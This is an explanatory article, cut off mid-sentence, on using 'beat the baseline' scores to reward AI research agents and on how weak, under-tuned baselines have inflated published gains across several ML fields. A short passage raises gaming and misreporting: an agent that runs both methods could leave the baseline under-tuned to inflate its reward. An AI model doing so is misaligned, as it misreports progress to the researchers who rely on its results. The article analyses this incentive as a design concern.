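# Rewarding AI Research Agents for Beating a Baseline, and the Weak-Baseline Problem in Machine Learning

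## What is a baseline, and how does beating one become a reward?

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing or simple method that researchers compare a new one against. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives logistic regression, an old and simple statistical classifier, as a sensible baseline for a deep neural network, and treats the baseline's performance as the minimum a new model must reach to be useful. Papers that propose a method usually support it by showing that it scored higher than the baseline on data that neither was trained on.

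Whether a new method beats a baseline depends as much on the baseline as on the new method. If the baseline ran with badly chosen settings, the new method can win without being any better. Human researchers have long had this problem, but it has become more pressing because AI systems now run experiments too. A research agent is an AI system that proposes, codes and runs machine-learning experiments. Its developers need a score for how well an experiment went, to use themselves or in training the agent. An obvious choice is to score whether the experiment beat the baseline.

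### How a comparison works

The simplest comparison has two methods, one dataset and one metric, which is a rule for turning a method's output into a number, such as the percentage of images it labels correctly. The researcher splits the dataset into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Each method learns from the training set. The researcher tries several versions of each method on the validation set and keeps the best one, then runs it on the test set to get the score that goes into the paper. The test set must stay untouched until then because the best version's validation score overstates how well it will do on new examples, since it came first partly through luck on the validation examples.

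The versions differ mostly in their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training starts. The standard example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. Researchers can rarely work out good values in advance, so they tune the hyperparameters by trying several values and keeping the best. The tuning budget is the number of trial runs, or the amount of compute, that they use to tune one method.

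Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how a method's score depends on this budget. If each trial draws its hyperparameters at random, then

P(best of *n* trials ≤ *v*) = P(one trial ≤ *v*)ⁿ

where *v* is any score. Suppose that one setting in ten works well. A single trial finds a good one 10% of the time, ten trials find one 65% of the time and twenty trials 88%. Most of the benefit comes early, and the curve of the expected best score flattens as the trials add up.

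The curve has a different shape for different methods, so the winner can depend on the budget, and a claim that one method beats another is incomplete without it. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a task of sorting sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy below about ten trials, but the network overtook it with more. The winner also changed with the budget when they measured it in time and compared three ways of supplying a text classifier with pretrained word representations. The simplest was preferable below two hours, and the one that required the most training was best at ten days.

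Two more quantities describe the result. The margin is the new method's score minus the baseline's score, or the reverse when lower scores are better. The headroom is the distance between the baseline's score and the best attainable score. The best attainable score is usually unknown, though a strong human result sometimes provides a minimum estimate of the headroom. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), AI systems had to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. The baseline code took 35.9 minutes, and the best solution from the automated search took 19.7, a margin of 16.2 minutes. The best human solution took about 2.1 minutes, so the headroom was at least 33 minutes, and the search had covered less than half of it.

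### A toy example

The following numbers are invented. An old method and a new one take the same test, with three different amounts of tuning.

| | Untuned | After 10 tuning runs | After 20 tuning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 70 | 75 | 76 |
| New method | 71 | 76 | 77 |

The new method beats the old one by 1 point in each column, which is its true gain at equal tuning. Twenty tuning runs add 6 points in either row, six times as much as the new idea does. A researcher who gives the new method twenty runs and leaves the old one untuned will report a margin of 7. Both scores are accurate, but readers will wrongly credit the whole difference to the new method. If the researcher instead tunes only the old method, the new one loses by 5 points, and a small but real improvement is discarded.

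The old method at 70 is a weak baseline, meaning one that scores lower than it would if it were properly chosen, implemented, tuned and evaluated. Here it is weak because it was under-tuned, meaning it had a smaller tuning budget than the new method.

Real comparisons are messier than the one in the table. Repeated runs of the same method give different scores, and tuning rarely helps two methods equally, as the sentiment classifiers showed. When it helps one more than the other, the gain depends on the tuning budget, so there is no single true gain. But the basic mistake is still fairly common. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized papers that credited changes in neural architecture with gains that came from hyperparameter tuning. Researchers who re-ran published work in metric learning and recommender systems have found similar cases.

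### How a score steers an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result with a number (the reward), and adjusting the model's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert writes the basic update as the direction to move the weights to make an action more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the action was. If that number is negative, the action becomes less likely. Training repeats this step over many batches of attempts.

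The reward can come from people, another model, or a program. For coding problems, a program can run the model's answer against a set of tests and give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this setup as common. A research agent's action is an idea or a code change, and scoring it requires running a whole experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), the reward for a valid solution is the score from the task's grader, with the sign flipped on tasks where lower is better.

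Si and colleagues also trained a model this way. The model proposed improvements to a piece of training code, and other software carried them out. The reward was the measured performance, or zero if the idea failed to run. Over 68 rounds on the language-model task, the average reward rose, but the best idea in each round got no better. The model had converged on two simple, dependable changes, which made up 51 of its 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end. The experimenters wanted breakthroughs, but they rewarded ideas that reliably ran and scored reasonably well, so the model learned to produce those.

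A score can also steer an agent without training it. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes a much-copied loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a language model reads a training script, proposes a change, runs the training for a fixed time, measures the error on validation data, and keeps or discards the change. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, maintains a population of candidate programs and gives the best ones back to language models to modify further. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out, all of this happens at run time and leaves the models' weights unchanged. Si and colleagues built a search of this type alongside their training experiment. Only ideas that outscored the baseline went back into the prompt, with instructions to combine their strengths.

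Run-time search doesn't change the model, so any behavior that a flawed score rewards ends with the search. Reinforcement learning trains the model toward that behavior, which can then show up in later work that nobody is scoring.

A baseline can shape those tendencies without appearing in a reward. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) recorded thousands of attempts by GPT-5 at machine-learning tasks and trained smaller models to imitate a selection of them. One of their two performance filters keeps only the attempts that beat the baseline. If the baseline is weak, mediocre attempts pass this filter and the smaller models learn to imitate them.

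### The other meaning of "baseline"

In reinforcement learning, "baseline" also has a second meaning, which has little to do with comparing methods. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a reward of 0.7 means almost nothing by itself, because it could be an excellent result on a very hard question or a poor one on an easy question. Training algorithms therefore subtract a reference number, called the policy-gradient baseline, from the reward. "Policy" here means the model being trained.

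GRPO, a widely used algorithm, uses the average reward of the model's answers to the same question as the baseline. If three answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, and their differences from it are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4. The algorithm makes the first two answers more likely and the third less likely. With the raw rewards, it would have made all three more likely by different amounts, and it would have needed many repetitions to separate the better answers from the worse ones.

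The purpose of the subtraction is to reduce noise, and under one condition it does so without changing what the model learns on average. Lambert states the condition: the policy-gradient baseline must not depend on the action that the algorithm is scoring. The proof is one line. Write π(*a*) for the probability of action *a*, *b* for the number subtracted, and ∇ for the rate of change as the weights move. Then the average contribution of *b* to the update is

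E[*b* ∇ log π(*a*)] = *b* ∇ Σ π(*a*) = *b* ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

Both senses of "baseline" can appear in one experiment. A second task from Si and colleagues was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. The comparison baseline was GRPO itself, which reached 48.0% accuracy, while the best solution from their search reached 69.4%. That solution removed some of GRPO's components, kept a group average as its policy-gradient baseline, and used carefully tuned hyperparameters.

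The same condition applies to margins. If a designer measures the old method once, fixes its score and subtracts it from the agent's result, that score is a constant like *b* above and doesn't change which actions training favours on average. If the agent runs the old method itself, the score depends on what the agent does, so the condition fails and the agent is learning to influence the subtracted score as well as its own result.

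### Why designers reach for it

Beating a baseline is attractive as a reward mainly because a computer can check it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten research codebases and four hours to improve the training algorithm in each. It then runs the original code and the agent's version on the same hardware, with the same time limit and scoring program, and compares the resulting models. No expert has to decide whether an idea is original or interesting, which would be slow, expensive and hard to do consistently.

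Comparison with a baseline also works for almost any task. The metrics in *AI4AI-Bench* include a rating of how attractive images look and the share of problems solved. Averaging these would not make sense, but improvement over a baseline is meaningful for both. The benchmark's ten tasks include work relevant to alignment, such as making a model forget chosen material. Outside machine learning proper, *Dr. Kernel* (2026) applies the idea to low-level code for graphics processors and reports how often a model's programs run at least 1.2 times as fast as a reference version.

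Designers can also produce the tasks in bulk. Cai and colleagues had a language model invent 1,000 research topics, find data for them, and write both the baseline code and the scoring script. The process ran without human supervision and, after automatic debugging, produced 555 working tasks. GPT-5 beat the baseline at least once on 360 of them. This is a lot of training material for very little labour, but the strength of all 555 baselines depended on the code the language model wrote.

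Designers still have to decide how much to reward a win. The simplest reward is a yes or no. Chi and colleagues argue that this is too sparse for reinforcement learning, because on most tasks most submissions fail to beat the baseline, and a near miss earns the same as a total failure. The simplest graded reward is the margin over the baseline. Chi and colleagues instead use a scale that gives 0 to a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 to the baseline and 1.0 to a perfect score. Above the baseline, the reward rises with the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that the agent has closed. In the toy example, with the old method at 76, the new one at 77 and a perfect score of 100, the agent would get 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/24, or about 0.14. AIRS-Bench, the set of 20 tasks behind *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), puts 0 at a minimum baseline and 1 at the best published result.

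It is unclear how many developers train agents on rewards like these. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that released research agents typically come with their training data but without a reward specification that outsiders could rerun. Published environments show that the components of such rewards are widely used, but how commercial laboratories use them is mostly not public.

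If an agent runs both methods in the table and receives the margin as its reward, a better idea earns it 1 point in a fair comparison. Leaving the old method untuned earns it 6 more points and saves twenty runs' worth of compute. Does this kind of reward teach agents to under-tune the baseline? If the agent shouldn't set the baseline, who should, and how would anyone know it was high enough?

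## How much published progress disappeared against properly tuned baselines?

Human researchers work under much the same reward. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Lin wrote in 2018 that a "win" over earlier methods was "pretty much a prerequisite" for a paper at a top venue in search research. Authors usually run both their own method and the baseline, and they gain nothing by making the baseline strong. In several fields, other researchers have strengthened the baselines and measured the gains again. Much of the published progress disappeared, though how much varied widely. In document search, a large and real gain came soon after the criticism.

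### Recommender systems

A recommender system picks a short ranked list of items, such as films or products, for each user. By the late 2010s, most new recommendation methods used deep neural networks, and their authors reported steady improvements. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) checked whether these methods beat older, much simpler ones.

To avoid hand-picking easy targets, they took every long paper from four leading conference series between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a deep-learning method for the task, 18 in all. Where code or data was missing, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code ran with minimal changes and they could get at least one of its datasets with the original training and test split. Only seven papers qualified.

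They re-ran these seven neural methods with the original data, metrics and evaluation procedure, and added simple baselines. One baseline recommends the most popular items to everyone. Others look for users with similar histories, or for items that the same people liked. They tuned each baseline over 35 trials, using a search program that chose later trials based on earlier results. The tuned baselines often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat the simple baselines, but it didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

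One of the methods that lost to simpler baselines was Collaborative Memory Networks, from 2018. The original paper reported the best hyperparameters for its own method but not how the baselines were tuned. The test hides one item from each user's history and counts how often the system ranks it in the top five. On a dataset called CiteULike-a, the neural method succeeded 80.7% of the time and a tuned search for similar users succeeded 82.1% of the time. On another, Epinions, a list of the most popular items scored 54.3% and the neural method 42.0%. The original paper had not tested the popularity list. The neural method still beat all the personalized baselines on Epinions, the best of which reached 38.2%.

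*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2021), a longer study, covered 26 relevant papers from six conference series, 12 of which were reproducible. Each baseline got 50 tuning trials this time. Simple methods, such as searching for similar users, beat eight of the 12 neural methods. When the researchers added older machine-learning baselines, such as linear models, only one neural method was still clearly ahead, and only on one dataset. Rendle and colleagues had found much the same in a related task, predicting users' ratings.

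The critics' comparisons may have been unfair to the neural methods. They tuned the baselines afresh but, with one exception in the longer study, ran the neural methods with their published hyperparameters. They defend this on the grounds that the original authors had chosen those values for the same code and datasets. This is reasonable if the original authors tuned their own methods well, which they had every reason to do, but the 2019 study left checking that for later. Each neural method also faced several baselines, which gave the baselines several chances to win by luck. That could explain some of the narrow defeats, but hardly a gap of 12 points on Epinions. Fourteen of the 26 papers were never tested because their code or data was unavailable or incomplete, so we don't know how their methods would have done.

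### Metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same kind get similar embeddings. Image search and face verification use it. Most new methods propose a new loss function, the formula that training tries to minimize. The standard baselines are two older losses. The contrastive loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, and the triplet loss does something similar with three images at a time.

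Metric learning researchers had reported huge advances over both. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found three kinds of problem in how they had measured these advances.

Some metric learning researchers changed other things along with the loss. A widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50, while the competing methods used the older GoogleNet. Both networks were already trained on general images. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scores 48.7% on a standard set of bird photographs and GoogleNet scores 41.1%, so the newer method started more than seven points ahead. Other researchers used larger embeddings or better ways of cropping the training images. In the code for one 2019 paper, a comment attributes a 2-point gain on the bird photographs to freezing some of the network's parameters, a step the paper doesn't mention.

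Most authors also had no validation set. They checked accuracy on the test set at intervals during training and reported the best value, so the published score included any luck on the test images.

The third problem was the metrics. Recall@1, a common one, measures only whether the single most similar image is of the right kind. A system can therefore score 100% when only the nearest of its ten nearest images is right, the same as a system that gets all ten right. Another common metric depends heavily on the number of categories in the dataset. An untrained GoogleNet scored 81 on it for a dataset with about 20,000 categories, and around 20 for datasets with about 200 categories.

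Musgrave and colleagues then compared 13 loss functions, plus one variant, using the same network, embedding size, batch size and image cropping for each. They gave each loss 50 tuning trials and scored every trial by four-fold cross-validation, training four times and holding out a different quarter of the training categories each time. They used the test set only after tuning, with ten training runs and confidence intervals. They also added a stricter metric that rewards a system for ranking all the matching images first.

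The table compares the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006, with the best of the losses published since 2016. The measure is the share of searches whose top result was correct.

| Dataset | Contrastive loss | Best newer loss | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% | −0.6% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% | +4.6% |
| Online products | 73.1% | 76.2% | +4.2% |

Many papers had reported relative gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and close to 50% over the triplet loss. Under the stricter metric, the largest gain over the contrastive loss in these results was about 13%, on the cars dataset. The newer losses are somewhat better on two of the three datasets, but the claimed gains were about ten times too large. Much of the excess came from very low baseline scores. Some of these scores seem to come from a single 2016 paper that implemented the two older losses poorly.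 Later authors kept citing that paper instead of running the losses themselves.

Holding everything except the loss constant can put some losses at a disadvantage, because the shared settings may suit others better. For example, all of them used the same learning rate for the main network. FastAP, one of the weakest performers, caught up with the rest on the bird photographs when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 256. The other results stayed roughly the same, so the original claims remain unsupported, but the exact ranking in such a test isn't very reliable.

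### Document retrieval

Document retrieval means ranking documents by their relevance to a query. The field has an unusually good record of past results, because since the 1990s research teams have tested their systems on the same documents and queries in an evaluation called TREC. The usual score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top. Anyone can compare a new result with the original TREC entrants' scores.

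*Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the scores published on TREC collections at two leading conferences, SIGIR from 1998 to 2008 and CIKM from 2004 to 2008. A short version of the study, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), puts the number of papers at 108. Many of their authors had reported significant improvements, but scores on the standard search task showed no upward trend. Terrier, a publicly available search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one collection, higher than all but four of the results published on that collection since. Scores on a web search task from 2003 did continue to improve.

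Part of this conclusion was too strong. TREC queries come in short and long forms, and the long ones give a system more information. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that the charts in the 2009 study mixed the two, so results on short queries appeared below a record usually set with long ones. When they kept only the short queries, published results had beaten the TREC record more than once on every collection, and on two collections most published results beat it. Weak baselines were still common, but the field had made progress.

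Kharazmi and colleagues also tested whether weak baselines do any harm, by applying several techniques for making search results more diverse to 71 TREC systems of varying quality. A significant gain over a weak system was a poor predictor of the gain over a strong one, and some of the techniques made strong systems worse. One likely reason is that a new technique and a good baseline often exploit the same information, so the technique adds less to a good baseline than to a weak one. These techniques therefore differ from the new idea in the last section's toy example, which added 1 point at every level of tuning. Researchers could test an idea like that on any baseline, provided that they treated both sides equally.

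The problem returned with neural networks. Lin took two papers from the previous two months and repeated their tests on Robust04, a TREC collection of news articles from 2004, using a traditional search method that combines BM25 and RM3. BM25 scores a document by how often the query's words appear in it, with more weight on rare words. RM3 takes the top documents from a first search, adds some of their words to the query and searches again. Lin tuned the combination in two ways, so the last column gives ranges.

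| | Best traditional baseline in the paper | Best neural model in the paper | Lin's tuned BM25 and RM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.295–0.297 |
| Paper 2 | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.296–0.299 |

The first paper tuned one of its baselines about as well as Lin did, but used a slightly worse starting method for the query expansion. That difference accounted for nearly all of its gain. The second paper called its baselines very strong, but none of them used query expansion. In fairness, its main experiments were on another collection.

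Lin acknowledged that two examples prove only that such papers exist. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), a team that included Lin, measured how common they were in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*. They looked for every paper with results on Robust04 in 11 journals and conference series from 2005 to 2018, and extracted usable scores from 109. In a third of these papers, the baseline scored below the median of the original 2004 entrants. In 60%, even the best result was below what RM3 achieves with its default settings. Only six papers reported a score above the best entry from 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009. These figures overstate the failure a little, because some of the papers were about speed or other matters and weren't aiming for record scores.

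Yang and colleagues then added five of the neural models to the tuned baseline. Only DRMM produced a significant improvement, raising the score from 0.303 to 0.315. Its inventors had reported a rise from 0.255 to 0.279, so the gain over the tuned baseline was about half the published one (0.012 versus 0.024). The test used one toolkit's versions of the five models and a limited amount of training data, and the other four might do better with more data.

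### The case where progress arrived

In December 2019, a year after the first article, Lin publicly took it back in *The Neural Hype, Justified!*. Keyaki (2022) explains why in *情報検索コミュニティにおけるニューラルネットワーク*, a Japanese commentary on the two articles. In October 2018, Google had introduced BERT, a neural network that learns from large amounts of general text before it is trained for a particular task. Lin now accepted that BERT and related models had improved search substantially.

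Yang and colleagues also used a second metric, which scores the top 20 results. The tuned traditional baseline reached 0.451 on it, and DRMM reached 0.472. Another group reported 0.538 for a system using BERT. Comparisons across papers are rough, but that is about 0.087 above the tuned baseline, more than four times DRMM's gain. Lin's group built a BERT system called Birch on the same software that had produced the tuned baselines. *Applying BERT to Document Retrieval with Birch*, by Akkalyoncu Yilmaz, Wang and colleagues (2019), reported state-of-the-art results on standard TREC news collections. In 2020, *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, by Lin, Nogueira and Yates, described the change as a paradigm shift.

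The tuned baseline worked as it should have. It showed that most of the earlier neural models added little and that half of DRMM's gain held up, and it then made BERT's much larger gain hard to dispute. The evidence in the 2018 article only supported a claim about the models that existed then, so anyone who had concluded from it that neural networks don't help with search would have been wrong within months.

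### Faster solvers for fluid equations

Most of the weak baselines so far were poorly tuned or poorly implemented. A baseline can also be weak because it is given a harder task than the new method. This happens often in work on fluid equations, which engineers solve with numerical programs that divide space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Machine-learning researchers try to produce a good enough answer faster, so they measure their margin over the baseline as a speed-up.

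McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a machine-learning solver with that of a standard solver on fluid-related partial differential equations. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard solver. They checked whether each of these 76 compared the solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard solver was an efficient one for the problem. Sixty of the 76 (79%) failed at least one of these tests. The grading relied on the researchers' judgment, but they passed articles when they were unsure.

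The first rule matters because researchers often timed their method against the very precise solver that had generated their training data. Their method was less precise, and the solver would also have been much faster at that lower precision. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten results with stronger baselines. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times as fast as the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning method. One reported speed-up of 12 times became a slowdown of 35 to 500 times. The most-cited article in the review had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times over a solver on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A different standard method gave comparable accuracy on a grid of 7 by 7, which reduced the speed-up to 7 times.

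The ten articles were mostly highly cited and dealt with one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, so the loss rate of seven in ten may not hold for harder problems. Across the review, articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains. If that pattern is general, the most impressive results will tend to come from comparisons with the weakest baselines.

Authors also tended to leave out comparisons they would have lost. McGreivy and Hakim showed this with a second group of 60 randomly chosen articles that used a type of network known to be slower than standard solvers. Only 8% of these mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the articles that claimed a win. The published record therefore overstates progress through both weak baselines and unreported losses, and re-running the published wins corrects only for the weak baselines.

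### Optimizers for language models

The most recent large re-test concerns optimizers, the rules for updating a model's weights during training. Language-model developers have long used an optimizer called AdamW. Inventors of newer optimizers have typically reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times, where 2 means reaching the same error with half as much training text. A real speed-up of 2 would save developers a lot of money, since pretraining, the first stage of training, makes up most of the cost of a large model. Yet few had switched. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that weak AdamW baselines were part of the reason.

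Many of the comparisons had taken AdamW's hyperparameters from the recipe published for GPT-3 in 2020. Wen and colleagues found that tuning just one of these, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, which is as large a speedup as most of the new optimizers were supposed to give.

They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with the same procedure. Starting from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper, they varied one hyperparameter at a time across a fixed list of values, kept any change that lowered the validation error by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change helped. They tuned every hyperparameter this way for six combinations of model size and training length. For six larger combinations, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had depended on scale.

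To turn errors into speed-ups, they fitted a curve for AdamW at each model size,

*L*(*D*) = *αD*^(−*B*) + *β*

where *L* is the error after training on *D* tokens (pieces of text), and *α*, *B* and *β* are constants. If a new optimizer reaches some error after 10 billion tokens and the curve shows that AdamW would need 13 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

No optimizer was twice as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best was about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times and no longer produced better scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon, one of its strongest rivals, averaged 67.0%. An extrapolation to 7 billion parameters put Muon slightly behind AdamW. Soap's inventors had tuned their AdamW baseline separately and claimed a speedup of only 1.4 times, and Wen and colleagues found this claim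 among the closest to their own measurements.

The 1.1 figure may not be final. Full tuning was too expensive at 1.2 billion parameters, so Wen and colleagues predicted the best hyperparameters from the smaller models. They checked the prediction with a full search for AdamW but not for the other optimizers, which might have done a little better with more tuning. They also didn't test anything larger, though the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon.

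Another careful re-test, done at the same time by Semenov and colleagues, found that the optimizers Mars and AdEMAMix beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead of Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute most of this difference to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with much smaller batches, which suit some optimizers better than others. Even two teams that both try to be fair can disagree about which optimizer is best, because there is no single correct setting for comparing them.

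Giving every method the same hyperparameters doesn't solve the problem either. The best value of weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, was about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value will handicap at least one of them. A fair comparison has to put equal effort into tuning each method, which is harder for a reader to check than equal settings.

### How common is the problem overall?

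These studies can't be combined into one overall estimate, such as "most published gains are false", mainly because of how the researchers chose their fields. Lin picked neural search because of the hype around it. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cited earlier signs of trouble in recommender systems, and Wen and colleagues started by asking why few developers used published speed-ups. Researchers are also more likely to write up a re-test that overturns a published result than one that confirms it.

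Critics who investigate only suspicious fields can overestimate how often weak baselines spoil comparisons. Suppose weak baselines spoil 80% of comparisons in the one-fifth of fields that look suspicious, and 20% in the rest. If every field has the same number of comparisons, critics who sample only the suspicious fields will find a share of 80%, while the overall share is 32%.

The figures also measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. McGreivy and Hakim's 79% is the share of claimed wins with an unfair comparison, including some where the new method would have won anyway. The 11 out of 12 in recommender systems is the share of reproducible methods that lost to at least one older method. A third of the search papers had a baseline below the 2004 median, a low standard that a weak baseline could still meet.

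The evidence is better within individual fields. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and McGreivy and Hakim all set rules for which papers to include and then tried to find every paper that qualified, so their figures cover more than a few bad examples. Estimating the share for machine learning as a whole would require a random sample of papers from many fields, with a well-tuned baseline for each. This would take a huge amount of expert work unless the baselines could be built automatically.

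The studies do show that the problem recurs. It appeared in search both before and after deep learning, and in fields with different metrics, baselines and, mostly, critics. For someone designing a reward, the size of the effect may matter more than its frequency. With small language models, as in the toy example, tuning the old method could improve results more than the best new idea.

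## How does a baseline end up weak without anyone cheating?

Honest researchers can end up with a weak baseline by tuning it less than the new method, leaving out the strongest older method, reusing a low score from an earlier paper, evaluating the baseline with unsuitable settings, or running it on faulty software. All of these have happened in published work, sometimes when researchers followed their field's accepted practices.

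### Unequal tuning

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's scores under random hyperparameters are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. A researcher runs the baseline once, but tries several settings for the new method and keeps the best.

| Trials for the new method | Average lead over the baseline | Chance that the new method wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
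| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

A new method that gets 20 trials will usually beat a baseline that gets one, even if the two are equally good. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the 20 trials will beat the baseline by 1.87 points on average. The new method has a 20 in 21 chance of winning whether or not the scores are normally distributed, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the best. The average lead grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 3 points would make it 5.6 points. With a standard deviation of 1 point, giving the baseline five trials would cut the lead from 1.87 points to 0.70.

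A clean test set removes only the part of this lead that came from luck on the validation examples. Any part that comes from better hyperparameters will show up again on new data and in other people's replications. That part is a real difference between the two trained models, but it was produced by tuning.

Dodge and colleagues, whose formula for the best of *n* trials appeared in the first section, proposed that authors publish the expected best score at every budget up to the one they used. This takes no extra experiments, because authors can estimate the curve from the trials they have already run:

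E[best of *n*] = Σ *v* × (*F*(*v*)ⁿ − *G*(*v*)ⁿ)

Here *v* runs over the scores, *F*(*v*) is the share of trials that scored *v* or less, and *G*(*v*) is the share that scored less than *v*. Suppose three trials scored 70, 72 and 77. For a budget of two trials, the weights on these scores are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, which gives an expected best score of 74.6, compared with an average of 73 for a single trial.

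The estimate is a little too low because the formula allows the same trial to count twice. Averaging the best result from each of the three possible pairs of different trials gives 75.3. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) proved that the estimator is biased downwards and found that it can also give poor confidence intervals. The curves are still informative, though small differences between them may not be.

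Dodge and colleagues applied the method to a published comparison on SciTail, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset's creators had compared their new model, DGEM, with three older ones. Random search needed about 20 trials to match DGEM's published score, but only two to match the simplest baseline's. With a large budget, every model scored well above its published number, and which model scored best depended on the budget. The original paper didn't describe any tuning, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose the search ranges themselves, and other ranges could give different numbers.

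Readers can rarely make this kind of correction, because they don't know the budgets. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 random papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

Giving two methods the same number of tuning trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Researchers already know roughly where to search for a familiar method's best settings, and the trial count doesn't include that experience. But if a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning for the winner won't change the conclusion.

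*Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023) shows how far under-tuning can distort a ranking. The study ran seven neural recommenders on three datasets, with and without tuning. The tuned versions got between 10 and 50 rounds of hyperparameter search. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant items appear near the top of a list of ten.

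| Dataset | Best tuned neural model | Worst tuned neural model | Best untuned neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Music | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Epinions | 0.149 | 0.031 | 0.015 |

On all three datasets, the worst of the tuned models beat every untuned one. The inventor of any of the seven could therefore have reported a win over six recent models by tuning only their own. On the film data, the worst of the tuned models scored well below a plain list of the most popular films, which scored 0.162.

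Shehzad and Jannach picked the untuned models' hyperparameters arbitrarily from the usual ranges. In practice, a researcher would more likely use default values that had worked on another dataset. The results therefore show what under-tuning can do, but its typical effect is probably smaller.

Shehzad and Jannach also read 21 recommender papers from five leading conference series in 2022. Six gave no information about the baselines' hyperparameters or tuning, and only two documented the search ranges and final values in detail for every method and dataset. None of the released code included the baselines. Shehzad and Jannach stress that baselines may have been tuned even if the papers don't document it, and admit to similar gaps in their own earlier papers.

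### Leaving out the strongest older method

Careful tuning doesn't help if the best older method isn't in the comparison. All seven of the neural models above were fairly recent, and Shehzad and Jannach suspect that reviewers would have accepted them as enough baselines. But a simple linear model called EASE would have come first on every dataset, with 0.343 on films, 0.086 on music and 0.164 on Epinions. Even with a random value for its only important hyperparameter, EASE would have ranked around the middle of the tuned models.

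Researchers who compare neural models only with other neural models can keep missing a simple method that performs better. Each paper's winner becomes the next paper's baseline, so the baselines always look up to date. In the recommender re-tests described in the last section, simple methods came out ahead partly because researchers had put them back into the comparison.

### Reusing low scores

Once someone publishes a poor result for a baseline, others can go on using it for years, as metric-learning researchers did with the 2016 implementation described earlier. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) describes a similar case on MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings. Researchers train on 90% of the ratings, predict the rest, and report the typical size of the error. For about five years they had published new methods that clearly beat matrix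 factorization, an older technique that gives each user and each film a list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match well.

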